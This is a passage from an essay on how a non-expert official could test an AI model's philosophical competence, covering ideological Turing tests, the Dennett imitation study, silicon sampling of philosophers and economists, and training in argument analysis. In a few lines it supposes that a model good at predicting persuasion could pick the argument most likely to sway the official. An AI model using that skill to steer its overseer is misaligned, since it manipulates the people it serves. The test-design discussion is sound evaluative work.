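Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet on it. He would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and whoever fooled more voters would win.

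A voter who guesses at random has a one-in-six chance of finding the pretender, so a perfect pretender should fool about 83% of voters. If a pretender fooled only half of them, voters would be finding the pretender three times as often as they would by guessing.

Caplan calls the ability to pass an ideological Turing test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", as long as the comparison is between people in the same field. But one of his commenters expected to pass easily because he had been a socialist before he became a libertarian. Another thought that people with minority views have an advantage because they constantly hear the majority's arguments. For a person, therefore, passing shows some mixture of exposure to opposing views and willingness to listen. Developers train AI models on text from nearly every camp, so a model gets the exposure without having to be objective or wise.

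In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), the legal scholar Ilya Somin reported that more readers found his attempt to state an opposing view unconvincing than convincing. He thought this was partly because they already knew he was a libertarian and partly because he had used too little aggressive rhetoric. The second reason suggests that someone can get an opposing view's arguments right and still fail the test because of tone.

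### How easily do people pass?

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) replaced the conversation with written arguments. They recruited 600 people in Britain, divided equally between the two sides of disputes over veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people then rated how much they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if someone who held the view rated it at least as high as the average rating for genuine arguments, rounded to the nearest point.

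| Writers, and whom they imitated | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of genuine arguments | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans, as vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% |
| Vegans, as non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents, as supporters | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters, as opponents | 5.00 | 5.57 | 54% |
| Remainers, as Leavers | 4.97 | 5.23 | 66% |
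| Leavers, as Remainers | 4.88 | 5.12 | 64% |

This version of the test has no baseline score for guessing, and Brand and colleagues leave open whether the pass rates are surprisingly high or low. The pass mark also depends on how highly each group rates its own side's arguments. Non-vegans were lukewarm about theirs, so a vegan could pass with a reason that non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with. When the researchers required a rating of at least "agree", the vegans' pass rate fell to 32%, while the non-vegans' stayed at 71%.

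People who said they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass the ideological Turing test. Those who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes a game version of the test that has people defend the other side to try to reduce their hostility towards it.

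The main difficulty for the official is that Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for the reasons people actually give, even if they aren't good ones, so "I am scared of needles" is an acceptable argument against vaccination. That makes sense for measuring open-mindedness, but a competent philosopher should be able to find the best case for a view, including arguments its holders haven't thought of. The paper quotes a stricter standard from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who advised critics to restate a target's position so well that the target wishes he had put it that way himself.

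Longer statements don't necessarily make the test harder. In the study behind Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, researchers randomly assigned 902 American partisans to write at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or why they were Republicans, so about half were pretending. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans, paid for accuracy, judged whether each statement was genuine. They did no better than chance, even on statements from their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A statistical model could tell the fake statements from the genuine ones about 70% of the time, so the two did differ.

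If ordinary partisans recruited online pass as often as people who sincerely hold the view, passing can't identify anyone with unusual understanding. The result may not hold for every topic or format. Experimental History mentions an earlier study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare. But the result is still a reason to distrust any version of the test that relies on a paragraph about familiar politics.

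### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins passed a much harder test. He had spent more than thirty years studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time), but had never practised physics. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), an expert in the field set seven questions about the waves, and Collins answered them. A working physicist answered them too. *Testing the Invisible College of Physics* (2006) reports that a panel of gravitational-wave researchers read both sets of answers and couldn't tell which were Collins's.

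Collins denies that he was bluffing. He and his colleague Robert Evans call what he had *interactional expertise*, fluency in a field's language without the ability to do the work. He couldn't build or run a detector, but he could discuss detectors with the people who did.

In a related experiment, described in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges couldn't identify colour-blind people just by talking to them about colour. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about red and green, so they know what to say. Collins, Evans and colleagues report in *Experiments with interactional expertise* that judges could identify pretenders who hadn't spent enough time among the people they were imitating.

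A conversation with experts can expose someone who knows their field only superficially, but it can't always distinguish a practitioner from someone who has listened to practitioners for long enough. A person needs years of listening to become that fluent, whereas a language model gets its fluency directly from its training.

### Four imitations of Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested whether people could tell Dennett's answers to philosophical questions from a language model's. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, further training on Dennett's writings. Then they asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to a question together and tried to identify Dennett's. Random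 guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, below the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well as the experts, at 48%. The 98 ordinary participants, who had to pick out the human philosopher's answer, averaged 1.20 correct answers out of five, or 24%.

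If participants either recognized the real answer or guessed at random, the experts' score of 51% means that they recognized Dennett's answer about 39% of the time. On the same assumption, ordinary participants, the group the official would belong to, recognized the human philosopher's answer about 5% of the time. The experts still chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as the average machine answer.

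Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, so the study is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI models can do. It remains good evidence about the test, because few people would credit GPT-3 with philosophical competence. GPT-3 often lost track of an argument within a page, yet specialists mistook its answers for those of a philosopher whose work they knew well. In *From Text to Discovery*, a review of how researchers use language models, Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues (2026) treat the result as a sign that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, but the participants were judging whether short answers sounded like Dennett's, and an answer can do that without any reasoning behind it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that they did not run a Turing test, because nobody could question the model about its answers.

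### Fairness and understanding

AI companies also test whether their models treat political opponents alike. In November 2025, Anthropic published an evaluation of political even-handedness. It gives a model pairs of requests on the same disputed topic, one from each side. One request might be for an essay in favour of a party's health policy, and the other for an essay in favour of its rival's. An AI grader then compares the two responses, checking whether the model engaged equally with both requests, acknowledged opposing views and refused either request.

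Checking whether a system treats opposing views equally is a sensible test of fairness, but a system can do well on it with very little understanding. Two shallow essays defending opposing views about the unborn would get full marks for equal treatment if they were equally long and polite. A system that understood both views perfectly would do badly if it argued for one and declined to argue for the other. The grader also isn't a supporter of either view, so it could approve an account that real supporters would reject.

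Philosophical competence can require treating opposing positions unequally. If the best argument for one position rests on an ambiguity and the best argument for the other doesn't, a good philosopher asked to assess them should say so. A model that has learned to make both sides of every dispute sound equally strong would hide this difference.

### What would make the test harder to fake?

The official could return to something like Caplan's chat room. Suppose five philosophers who think living patients should come first join the model, which pretends to agree with them. Thirty other philosophers who hold the same view question all six and vote on which one is pretending. An assistant delays every answer by the same amount and rewrites it in the same plain style, so that speed or polish doesn't reveal which answers are the model's.

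If the judges guess, about five of the thirty will pick the model. Assuming they vote independently, ten or more would do so by luck only about 2% of the time. The official can count the votes without knowing any philosophy, and her political opponents will get the same count.

A pass, however, only means that the judges found no clear difference, and careless judges rarely find one. She therefore also needs to test a known impostor in a separate session, such as a student who has spent an afternoon reading an encyclopedia article on the view. If the judges can't identify the student, their failure to identify the model is no evidence that it understands the view. She can also use the student's result to estimate roughly how often an incompetent candidate passes.

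The judges should hold the view and know it well. One of Caplan's commenters suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals more easily than conservatives. But holding the view wasn't enough in the American study, where partisans couldn't spot impostors in their own party. In the Dennett study, people who read philosophy did twice as well as people who didn't.

Questioning matters because a system may have memorized a good first answer. Suppose the model says that living patients have claims on a hospital that people not yet born lack. A judge could ask whether a baby due next week has such a claim, and then whether a baby due in a year does. The model has to defend its own wording, and no published discussion is likely to contain that exact exchange. Experimental History cautions that if conversation is added, judges may not know which questions to ask, and everyone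 may look suspicious under questioning. Knowledgeable judges help with the first problem. For the second, the judges also question five sincere philosophers, so the official can see how often honest people arouse suspicion.

The official could also use cases that the view's supporters haven't discussed in print. Several supporters would first write down their verdicts separately, and she would then ask the model what the view implies. She should discard any case on which the supporters disagree, because the model's answer can't be wrong where the view gives no clear answer.

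The hardest version of this test to fake may be one that asks where two camps would disagree. Suppose two groups both want to spend this year's budget on living patients. The first thinks people not yet born matter less. The second thinks they matter just as much, but that nobody knows how to help them. The groups use many of the same phrases, but they should disagree about whether to fund a cheap repair that is certain to stop a hospital's water supply from poisoning children born thirty years from now, if the same money could give today's patients a slightly smaller benefit.

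The official could ask the model to invent such a case, along with one on which the groups will agree, and put both to members of each group. If 18 of 20 people in one group and 4 of 20 in the other choose the repair, the model has found a real difference between them. A model that is only persuasive would have little chance to sway the participants, because they never see its explanation and a neutral editor can reword the cases to remove any slant. The model could still borrow a famous case from the literature that is known to divide people, so the official should require one about a policy her ministry has only just drafted.

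### When would an imitation amount to understanding?

Imitation and understanding may not be opposites. In a 2006 column quoted in the forum thread *Faking It*, Daniel Davies asked whether Collins had simulated an understanding of physics or actually had one. If someone can answer whatever the experts ask, it isn't clear what he fails to understand.

The objection becomes stronger as the questioning gets longer. Suppose a judge can choose among 100 sensible questions at each of 30 turns. A system that relied on prepared answers would need scripts for 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different conversations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored every sensible conversation of a given length, to show that something could in principle pass a Turing test without intelligence. Nobody could build such a machine for more than a short conversation. A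 system that holds up under long questioning must therefore be working out its answers somehow.

The objection is even stronger in philosophy. Collins could talk about detectors without being able to build one, but much of philosophical practice is talk. If a system can defend a view against new objections for days, draw the right distinctions and apply the view correctly to unfamiliar cases, it is already constructing and criticizing arguments, which is a large part of philosophical competence. Anyone who calls this mere imitation would need to explain what is missing.

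An hour-long test falls far short of that. Many of its questions will resemble published ones, and a system can infer a supporter's probable answer from general patterns in how supporters write, without tracking which premise the argument depends on. Such answers may be enough until a judge asks a question that turns on that premise.

Even an unlimited test would not show whether a system can weigh arguments. To pass as a supporter of a view, a system has to reproduce the supporters' blind spots as well as their insights, because admitting a fatal flaw they overlook would reveal that it was pretending. It could therefore pass as a supporter of both sides without being able to tell which has the better case. If it passed, the official could trust it to explain the two positions it rejected, but she would still need other evidence that the third, which it recommended, was better than either.

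## What does predicting philosophers' opinions show?

A system that can pass as a supporter of either view may also know how many supporters each view has. The official could ask the model what share of philosophers think that people not yet born should count equally, then check its answer by surveying philosophers. A non-expert can do this even though nobody can look up how much people not yet born should count.

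### Two surveys and a guessing game

In November 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 philosophers at 99 departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, on 30 questions such as whether God exists and whether the mind is physical. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports the results. They ran a larger survey in 2020, with 100 questions, and 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited (23%) completed it. For five of the questions, the table shows how many of those who answered accepted or leaned towards each view.

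| Question in 2020 | More popular view | Less popular view | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does God exist? | No: 67% | Yes: 19% | 14% |
| Is moral realism true (are there moral facts)? | Yes: 62% | No: 26% | 12% |
| Should one divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one? | Yes: 63% | No: 13% | 23% |
| Should one push a man off a bridge to save the five? | No: 56% | Yes: 22% | 22% |
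| How many boxes should one take in Newcomb's problem? | Two: 39% | One: 31% | 30% |

These figures are good for checking predictions of what the respondents said, but less good for checking predictions of what philosophers in general believe. Three quarters of those invited didn't finish the survey. The organizers also included no questions from non-Western or non-analytic traditions, because they couldn't find any that enough respondents would know and that worked as multiple choice.

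Alongside the 2009 survey, the philosophy website PhilPapers hosted a "metasurvey" in which people predicted the survey's results. PhilPapers reports that 727 people took part, including 438 professional philosophers and people with doctorates. They did badly. For many questions, according to PhilPapers, the average guess by philosophers in the surveyed departments about their own group was off by 20% or more. Averaging should have cancelled out individual mistakes, so many of these philosophers must have shared the same mistaken picture of their profession.

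Each participant also received a personal score, the average error per answer option. In *How did you do on the Metasurvey?*, a thread on the site's forum, Kerr (2009) reported an error of 11.6%. Another participant had an error of 18.6% and ranked 575th. If the ranking included all 727 participants, about four in five did better than he did. He had expected most questions to divide philosophers almost evenly, but the leading answers were more popular than he thought.

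These scores are the best available human baseline for the official's test, though they may understate what philosophers could do if they tried. The organizers considered offering a prize for the best predictions but decided against it because they didn't want to encourage people to guess when they had no idea.

Philosophers can predict their peers' answers better on some questions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what proportion of citizens will believe that digital minds exist ten years after someone creates the first one, and asked them to predict their own group's median answer. Experts from philosophy, science and social science predicted 61.7% on average, and their actual median was 66%. Specialists in digital minds predicted 46.6%, and their median was 55%. Both groups came much closer than philosophers often did in 2009, but this was only one question.

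Members of other professions may misjudge their colleagues' views too. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey and metasurvey of language technology researchers, modelled on the 2009 ones. It suggests that social media or a few dominant voices can distort researchers' idea of what others in their field think. Prolific authors are also overrepresented in the published text that language models learn from, so the models could easily pick up the same distortion.

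### How to score a predicted distribution

Suppose 60% of philosophers accept a view, 25% reject it and 15% give some other answer, while the model predicted 75%, 15% and 10%. A simple measure of its error is half the sum of the differences:

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |f_i-s_i|=\frac{15+10+5}{2}=15\text{ points}$$

Here $f_i$ is the predicted share for answer $i$ and $s_i$ is the true share. An error of 15 points means that 15 of every 100 respondents would have to change their answers for the prediction to be correct. The sum is halved because each of those 15 people is counted twice, once in a share that is too high and once in a share that is too low.

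The metasurvey instead averaged the differences over the answer options, which would give 30/3, or 10 points, for this prediction. On a question with three options, Kerr's 11.6% would be an error of 17.4 points by the first measure. The official has to use the same measure for the model and the philosophers, or the model could seem better than them when it is worse.

She also needs to know how well someone with no knowledge of philosophers' opinions would do. In this example, guessing that a third of philosophers chose each of the three answers gives an error of 26.7 points, so the model's error was about 44% smaller.

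Even a perfect forecaster will have some error, because a survey reaches only some philosophers. If the profession were divided 60, 25 and 15 percent among three answers, someone who knew the exact division would still be off by about 5 points on average with a random sample of 100, and by about 1.6 points with a sample of 1,000. Small differences between models therefore mean little unless the survey is large or has many questions.

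Another problem is that some respondents choose several answers. In 2020, the shares for the three main theories of ethics and for "other" answers added up to about 118%, because many philosophers endorsed more than one theory. The official should make respondents choose one answer or score each answer as a separate yes-or-no question.

### Can AI models simulate a profession?

Researchers have mostly tested AI models in a different way, called *silicon sampling*. They describe a respondent to the model, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for everyone in the sample.

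Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, simulated the answers of 277 real philosophers whose public profiles listed their specialisms, interests, university and doctorate. They gave each profile to seven models and asked for answers to the 100 questions from the 2020 survey. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models, and a version of one of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B, that Shi and Haupt had trained further on philosophers' answers. They then compared the simulated answers with the philosophers' own.

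The simulated philosophers disagreed with one another much less than the real ones. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the variance of answers to a question averaged 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the simulated ones, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the real variance, but on 10 of the 100 questions it predicted the same answer for every philosopher.

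The models also relied too heavily on a philosopher's specialism. This worked for the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists in the 2020 survey were theists, but failed for other fields. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Among the 277, the gap was only 2 points, but the models predicted 69. Four models also predicted that philosophers of biology would be about 43 points more likely, on average, to accept the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism rather than, say, a chain of memories. The 2020 survey found no significant difference. The models seem to have matched the word "biology" with the word "biological". The 277 included fewer than five specialists in each of these two fields, so the comparison with the full survey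 is more reliable.

Shi and Haupt also examined which opinions go together. For example, philosophers who think the mind is physical also tend to be atheists, with a correlation of about 0.52. The six strongest patterns of this kind accounted for 22% of the variation in real philosophers' answers, compared with 28% to 34% for simulated philosophers, so a simulated philosopher's opinions were easier to infer from a few general tendencies. The patterns also differed. The strongest one among real philosophers linked questions about logic, metaphysics and the mind, while GPT-4o's linked mostly questions about consciousness and the mind. Shi and Haupt then measured how closely the correlations between pairs of questions in the simulated data matched those in the real data. The best model scored only 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match.

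That last result is weaker evidence against the simulation than it seems, because the philosophers had publicly answered only 19% of the questions on average. If answering one question was independent of answering another, only about ten people would have answered any given pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. Even a perfect simulation would have matched such data poorly. The missing answers could also explain part of the difference in variance, if philosophers mostly answered the questions on which they had firm views. But they can't easily explain the exaggerated effects of specialism, because the full survey of 1,785 philosophers doesn't show effects nearly as strong.

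Further training made Llama's answers even more uniform. Shi and Haupt used *direct preference optimization*, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the preferred answer was one a philosopher had given, and the other was its opposite. After training on 3,434 such pairs, the overall strength of the correlations in Llama's answers was closer to the human pattern, with a measure of the mismatch falling by 60%. But the variance of its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions it gave every philosopher the same answer. Shi and Haupt can't tell whether the greater uniformity came from too little data, overfitting or the training method itself, which may push a model towards one "correct" position on each question.

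The official should worry most about the subjects on which the models did worst. Prediction errors were lowest in the philosophy of science and highest in the philosophy of religion. Applied ethics, which includes the official's question, was the third worst of 14 areas. Some of this error is unavoidable, since philosophers disagree more about arguments for God's existence than about whether other people have minds. But an official who asked such a model what philosophers think about a divisive moral question might get the impression that they mostly agree.

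### Right about the average, wrong about the people

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, report a much closer match. They used an earlier survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements about whether science describes reality, from 0% (entirely wrong) to 100% (entirely right). The statements included "Electrons exist" and "General relativity is a true theory". GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then answered as each of the 535 people. The average ratings by the real and simulated respondents differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers.

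This is compatible with Shi and Haupt's results, because a model can get a group's average right and still misrepresent its members. Suppose half of a group rates a statement 95 and the other half rates it 25, for an average of 60. A model that predicts 60 for everyone gets the average right but is wrong about every member and misses their disagreement.

The simulated ratings in this study also varied less than the real ones, with a standard deviation 14.7 points lower for physicists and 12.2 points lower for philosophers. They clustered around the middle of their range, while people's ratings were spread across the scale or piled up at one end. The simulated respondents also held more coherent positions than the real ones. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera accept that the resemblance can be weak for individuals. Both studies therefore agree that simulated experts are too uniform and too coherent,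 and differ mainly in whether they emphasize this or the average resemblance.

The philosophers in Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's study were also easier to simulate, because the researchers told the model which position each of them held in the debate. It takes little insight to predict that a scientific realist believes in electrons. The physicists are a better test, since their profiles contained only details such as their field and years of experience. Even so, a match within 8 or 9 points doesn't mean much until we know how close a simple guess would have come. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared two open models with a survey of 30 European countries. The models recovered almost nothing about individuals, and a regional average from ordinary survey data predicted the countries' averages better than the models did.

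Details of the method may also explain some of the difference. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) shows that researchers' choices in setting up simulated samples can greatly change how faithful those samples seem, even in reanalyses of published data. A result from one set-up may therefore not hold for another.

The official can avoid many of these problems by asking for the percentages directly. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model can often describe how answers should be distributed but fail to reproduce that distribution when it answers repeatedly. A model might correctly report that philosophers are divided 60 to 40 and still give the majority answer every time it plays a philosopher. The uniformity that Shi and Haupt found may therefore partly reflect their method, especially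 since they set the models to give their most likely answer each time.

But asking a model directly doesn't guarantee that it will detect disagreement. In Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI*, a reader asked ChatGPT to predict how philosophers would react to a new AI tool for searching the philosophical literature. It predicted a mixture of curiosity, cautious optimism and scepticism. The real comments ranged from enthusiasm to existential alarm, and many were about what philosophy is for rather than the tool. This was one informal test, but ChatGPT predicted a moderate reaction from a divided group, which is the same kind of mistake the simulated philosophers made.

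### What happens when experts divide

Economics has a larger record of expert opinion than philosophy. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) used 885 propositions that panels of leading economists had judged between 2011 and 2026, giving 45,983 responses. They asked 15 models to answer each proposition as an expert economist, on a five-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and checked whether each answer matched the economists' most common answer.

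The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched it 65% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, did so 45% of the time. The models did worse on propositions from after 2019. But when Gürdal and Torul took into account how divided and uncertain the economists were, the estimated effect of a proposition's year shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant. The models mainly had trouble with contested questions, and recent propositions were more often contested.

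Part of this result comes from the scoring. If 35% of economists agree with a proposition, 33% are uncertain and 32% disagree, "uncertain" counts as a wrong answer even though nearly as many economists chose it as chose "agree", a limitation Gürdal and Torul acknowledge. A test that scores the whole predicted distribution avoids this problem, because a model that predicts an even division gets full credit when the experts are evenly divided.

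Giving credit for near misses can make a system look more skilled than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within one step of the most common answer 97% of the time. But a system that always answered "Agree" would come within one step of 82% of the individual economists' answers, excluding those who gave no opinion, because the economists rarely disagreed with any statement.

The models also gave higher confidence ratings than the economists, averaging 7.5 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 5.8. Grok 4.1 averaged 8.4 despite having the lowest accuracy. The official couldn't have used the models' confidence to tell which questions divided economists. She has more reason to care about this than an economist would, because experts are divided on nearly every philosophical question she needs help with.

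### From prediction to competence

If the official runs a good test and the model predicts philosophers' answers almost perfectly, it may have memorized them. The results of the 2009 and 2020 surveys are public, question by question, so a system could report that 62% of philosophers accept moral realism without being able to say anything sensible about the view.

New questions rule this out, but they still test knowledge of philosophers more than philosophical ability. A good pollster can predict how doctors will vote without knowing any medicine. Philosophers did poorly in the metasurvey, which suggests that someone can be good at philosophy and bad at predicting philosophers' opinions. Competent and merely persuasive AI systems will both have been trained on a great deal of philosophers' writing, which may be enough to predict those opinions, in which case the test's likelihood ratio is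 close to 1.

The profession may also be wrong. Wei Dai uses Newcomb's problem as his example of bad philosophy by professionals. More respondents to the 2020 survey would take both boxes than would take one, and among the 48 decision theory specialists who answered the question, 73% would take both and 21% would take one. Someone who trusts specialists will see this as evidence for taking both boxes, while Dai would see it as evidence that specialists make the mistake more often than other respondents. A model could predict all of these percentages correctly without being able to work out which answer is right.

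Prediction does have one advantage over scoring a model by whether it agrees with philosophers. A model whose answer to Newcomb's problem differs from most philosophers' can still get full marks for predicting theirs, so the test doesn't penalize originality. The official can ask the model for both its own answer and its prediction of philosophers' answers, the same pair of questions that the Bayesian truth serum uses. Where the two differ, she can send the model's reasons for its own answer to philosophers on both sides.

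Expert opinion is also less stable than a table of percentages suggests. Shi and Haupt cite a 2012 paper by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, on order effects in professional philosophers' moral judgments. An order effect occurs when people's judgment of a case depends on which other case they read first. For example, someone who has just refused to push a man off a bridge may become less willing to divert the trolley. Training in philosophy evidently doesn't prevent this.

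Because of order effects, the survey results used to score the model depend partly on how the questions are presented, so a model that predicts them perfectly must also predict the philosophers' bias. To score well, a model that reasoned better than the philosophers would have to predict their answers even where its own differed. Order effects also weaken the case for treating philosophers' quick verdicts as a standard of good philosophy. They are weaker evidence against the views philosophers defend in print, which have usually survived years of objections. The official could reduce the problem by giving different respondents the questions in different orders. She could also ask the model for its own verdicts in both orders, in separate conversations, as another consistency check.

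### Harder predictions

The simplest improvement is to use an unpublished survey. The official could write twenty questions about her ministry's new policies, get the model's predictions, seal them, and only then send the questions to several hundred philosophers. A second group of philosophers should also predict the results, with a prize for accuracy, to provide a better human baseline than the metasurvey did. It would help to include some specialists in the ethics of future generations, since Kerr noticed that some groups of specialists were much better than others at predicting their own field.

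She could then ask which opinions tend to be held together, where the simulated philosophers were weakest. For example, what share of philosophers who think the unborn should count for less also think that a hospital may borrow against its future budget to treat today's patients? A model that has learned only how popular each view is can't answer this, and one that matches words will sometimes be badly wrong, as with biology and the biological view. It helps to know which views support one another and which only sound related, and that knowledge is part of philosophical competence. But opinions also cluster for social reasons, such as who taught whom.

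Predicting how opinion will change seems more demanding, since the answer doesn't exist yet. In 2009, at comparable departments, internalism about moral motivation was 5 points more popular than externalism. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must feel at least some motivation to do it. By 2020, externalism was 3 points ahead. This was one of the larger changes in those eleven years, so predicting no change would have worked well on most questions. A model's forecasts have to beat that baseline to show anything. Even then, opinion can change because older philosophers retire or departments hire in different fields, and a model could predict this from job advertisements even if it couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved.

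In the version closest to philosophy, the model predicts which arguments will change experts' minds. Suppose 200 philosophers rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that the unborn should count equally. The official randomly divides them into four groups of 50. Three groups each read a different new argument against equal weight, the fourth reads something irrelevant, and everyone rates the claim again. The model predicts the average change in each group in advance.

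This test would need a lot of philosophers. If individual changes typically vary by about 20 points, the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of 4 points, so the official could rank two arguments with reasonable confidence only if their effects differed by about 8 points. Philosophers who have thought about a question for years may not change their opinions that much. Halving the error would take 800 philosophers, and only 1,785 completed the whole 2020 survey. She would do better to use many arguments on different topics and score the model on all of them together.

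A persuader might also do very well, since it is good at predicting which arguments change people's minds. To make the test harder for a persuader, the official could include arguments that contain a subtle mistake and ask the philosophers to rate the claim a third time, after they have read the best replies. The model would have to predict both the first change in their ratings and how much of it would remain after the replies. A persuader may correctly predict that an argument will sound convincing, but it would be harder for it to predict that the argument will fail once someone points out an ambiguity in the second premise. The test would still miss mistakes that nearly all philosophers share, because it scores the model against their opinions.

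Rewarding this ability is also risky, because a model that can predict which of three arguments will persuade a group of philosophers can choose the one most likely to persuade the official. She should therefore have people write the arguments for the test, and she shouldn't let the model choose which arguments she reads just because it scored well.

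## Can laypeople be taught to check an AI's philosophical argument?

A score based on philosophers' opinions reflects any mistake that most philosophers share. The official would depend less on philosophers if she could check the model's argument herself, perhaps with the model as her teacher. A system that understands an argument should be able to explain it well enough for a layperson to find its weak points. She could then score systems by how many flaws people find after learning from each one.

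After an explanation, someone may feel that she understands an argument, be able to restate it, or be able to find its flaws. She can test the argument only if she can find its flaws, and feeling that she understands it is an especially poor guide to whether she can.

### Feeling sure and being able to check

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people easily overrate their understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again, and the second ratings were lower. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The parts of an argument have to work together, like those of a mechanism, so people probably overrate their understanding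 of arguments too.

Fluent teaching can increase overconfidence. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and her colleagues showed students a video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes. Students who watched the fluent version thought they had learned more, but their learning was not significantly better. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues report the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. But Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* that fluency can sometimes affect learning too. In either case, AI models are nearly always fluent, so an official can't judge a model's argument well by how enlightening it feels.

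Being able to restate an argument is better evidence of understanding than feeling that you understand it, but people can restate a bad argument perfectly without noticing what is wrong with it. Someone could recite the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs and still look for the hidden "ought" in the wrong premise.

### Taking page four apart

Suppose the doubtful step on page four says that a policy can't wrong people unless it leaves them worse off, that hospital policies affect who is born, and that people who would otherwise never have existed aren't worse off for being born. It concludes that hospital policies can't wrong people not yet born. The official can start by numbering the premises and the conclusion:

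1. A policy wrongs someone only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. A policy doesn't leave someone worse off if that person would never have existed without it.
3. Hospital policies affect which people are born.
4. So hospital policies can't wrong anyone who is not yet born.

Next, she tests whether the conclusion follows by trying to describe a case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. She ignores whether the premises are actually true. Suppose a woman is eight months pregnant, and the hospital decides not to repair a pipe that will poison her baby. The baby would have been born whatever the hospital decided, so premise 2 doesn't apply. The premises don't rule out that the hospital wrongs this baby, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

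Before rejecting the argument, she should try to repair it. She could strengthen premise 3 to say that hospital policies determine the existence of everyone not yet born, but that is plainly false. Or she could narrow the conclusion to people who would never have existed without the policy. The narrower conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone, but it no longer covers the baby.

The official can then ask critics of the repaired argument which premise they reject. Suppose most reject premise 1, because they think a policy can wrong the people it creates by giving them terrible lives. She can't settle that dispute, but she now knows which sentence the step depends on and can show it to ministers and her opponents.

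Finally, she waits until the next day, writes the argument out from memory, and explains why it needs each premise. If she can't say what would go wrong without premise 2, she has memorized the premises without understanding how they support the conclusion. She has to do this without the model, because its help can hide gaps in her understanding.

### Does training in argument analysis work?

Most people need practice to check an argument well. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton University in which first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers, putting each claim in its own box. A green bracket marked "because" joins claims that support a conclusion only together, while independent reasons get separate brackets. A red bracket marked "however" introduces an objection, and a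 dashed border marks a premise that the author left unstated. The map therefore shows that refuting one of the joined claims would remove the whole reason but wouldn't affect an independent one.

Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, mostly ones who had wanted to take the seminar but couldn't get a place. Both groups took a logical reasoning test from the American law school admission exam at the beginning and end of the semester. On average, seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others 0.5 more. These gains were 0.71 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar students had started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for that reduces their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

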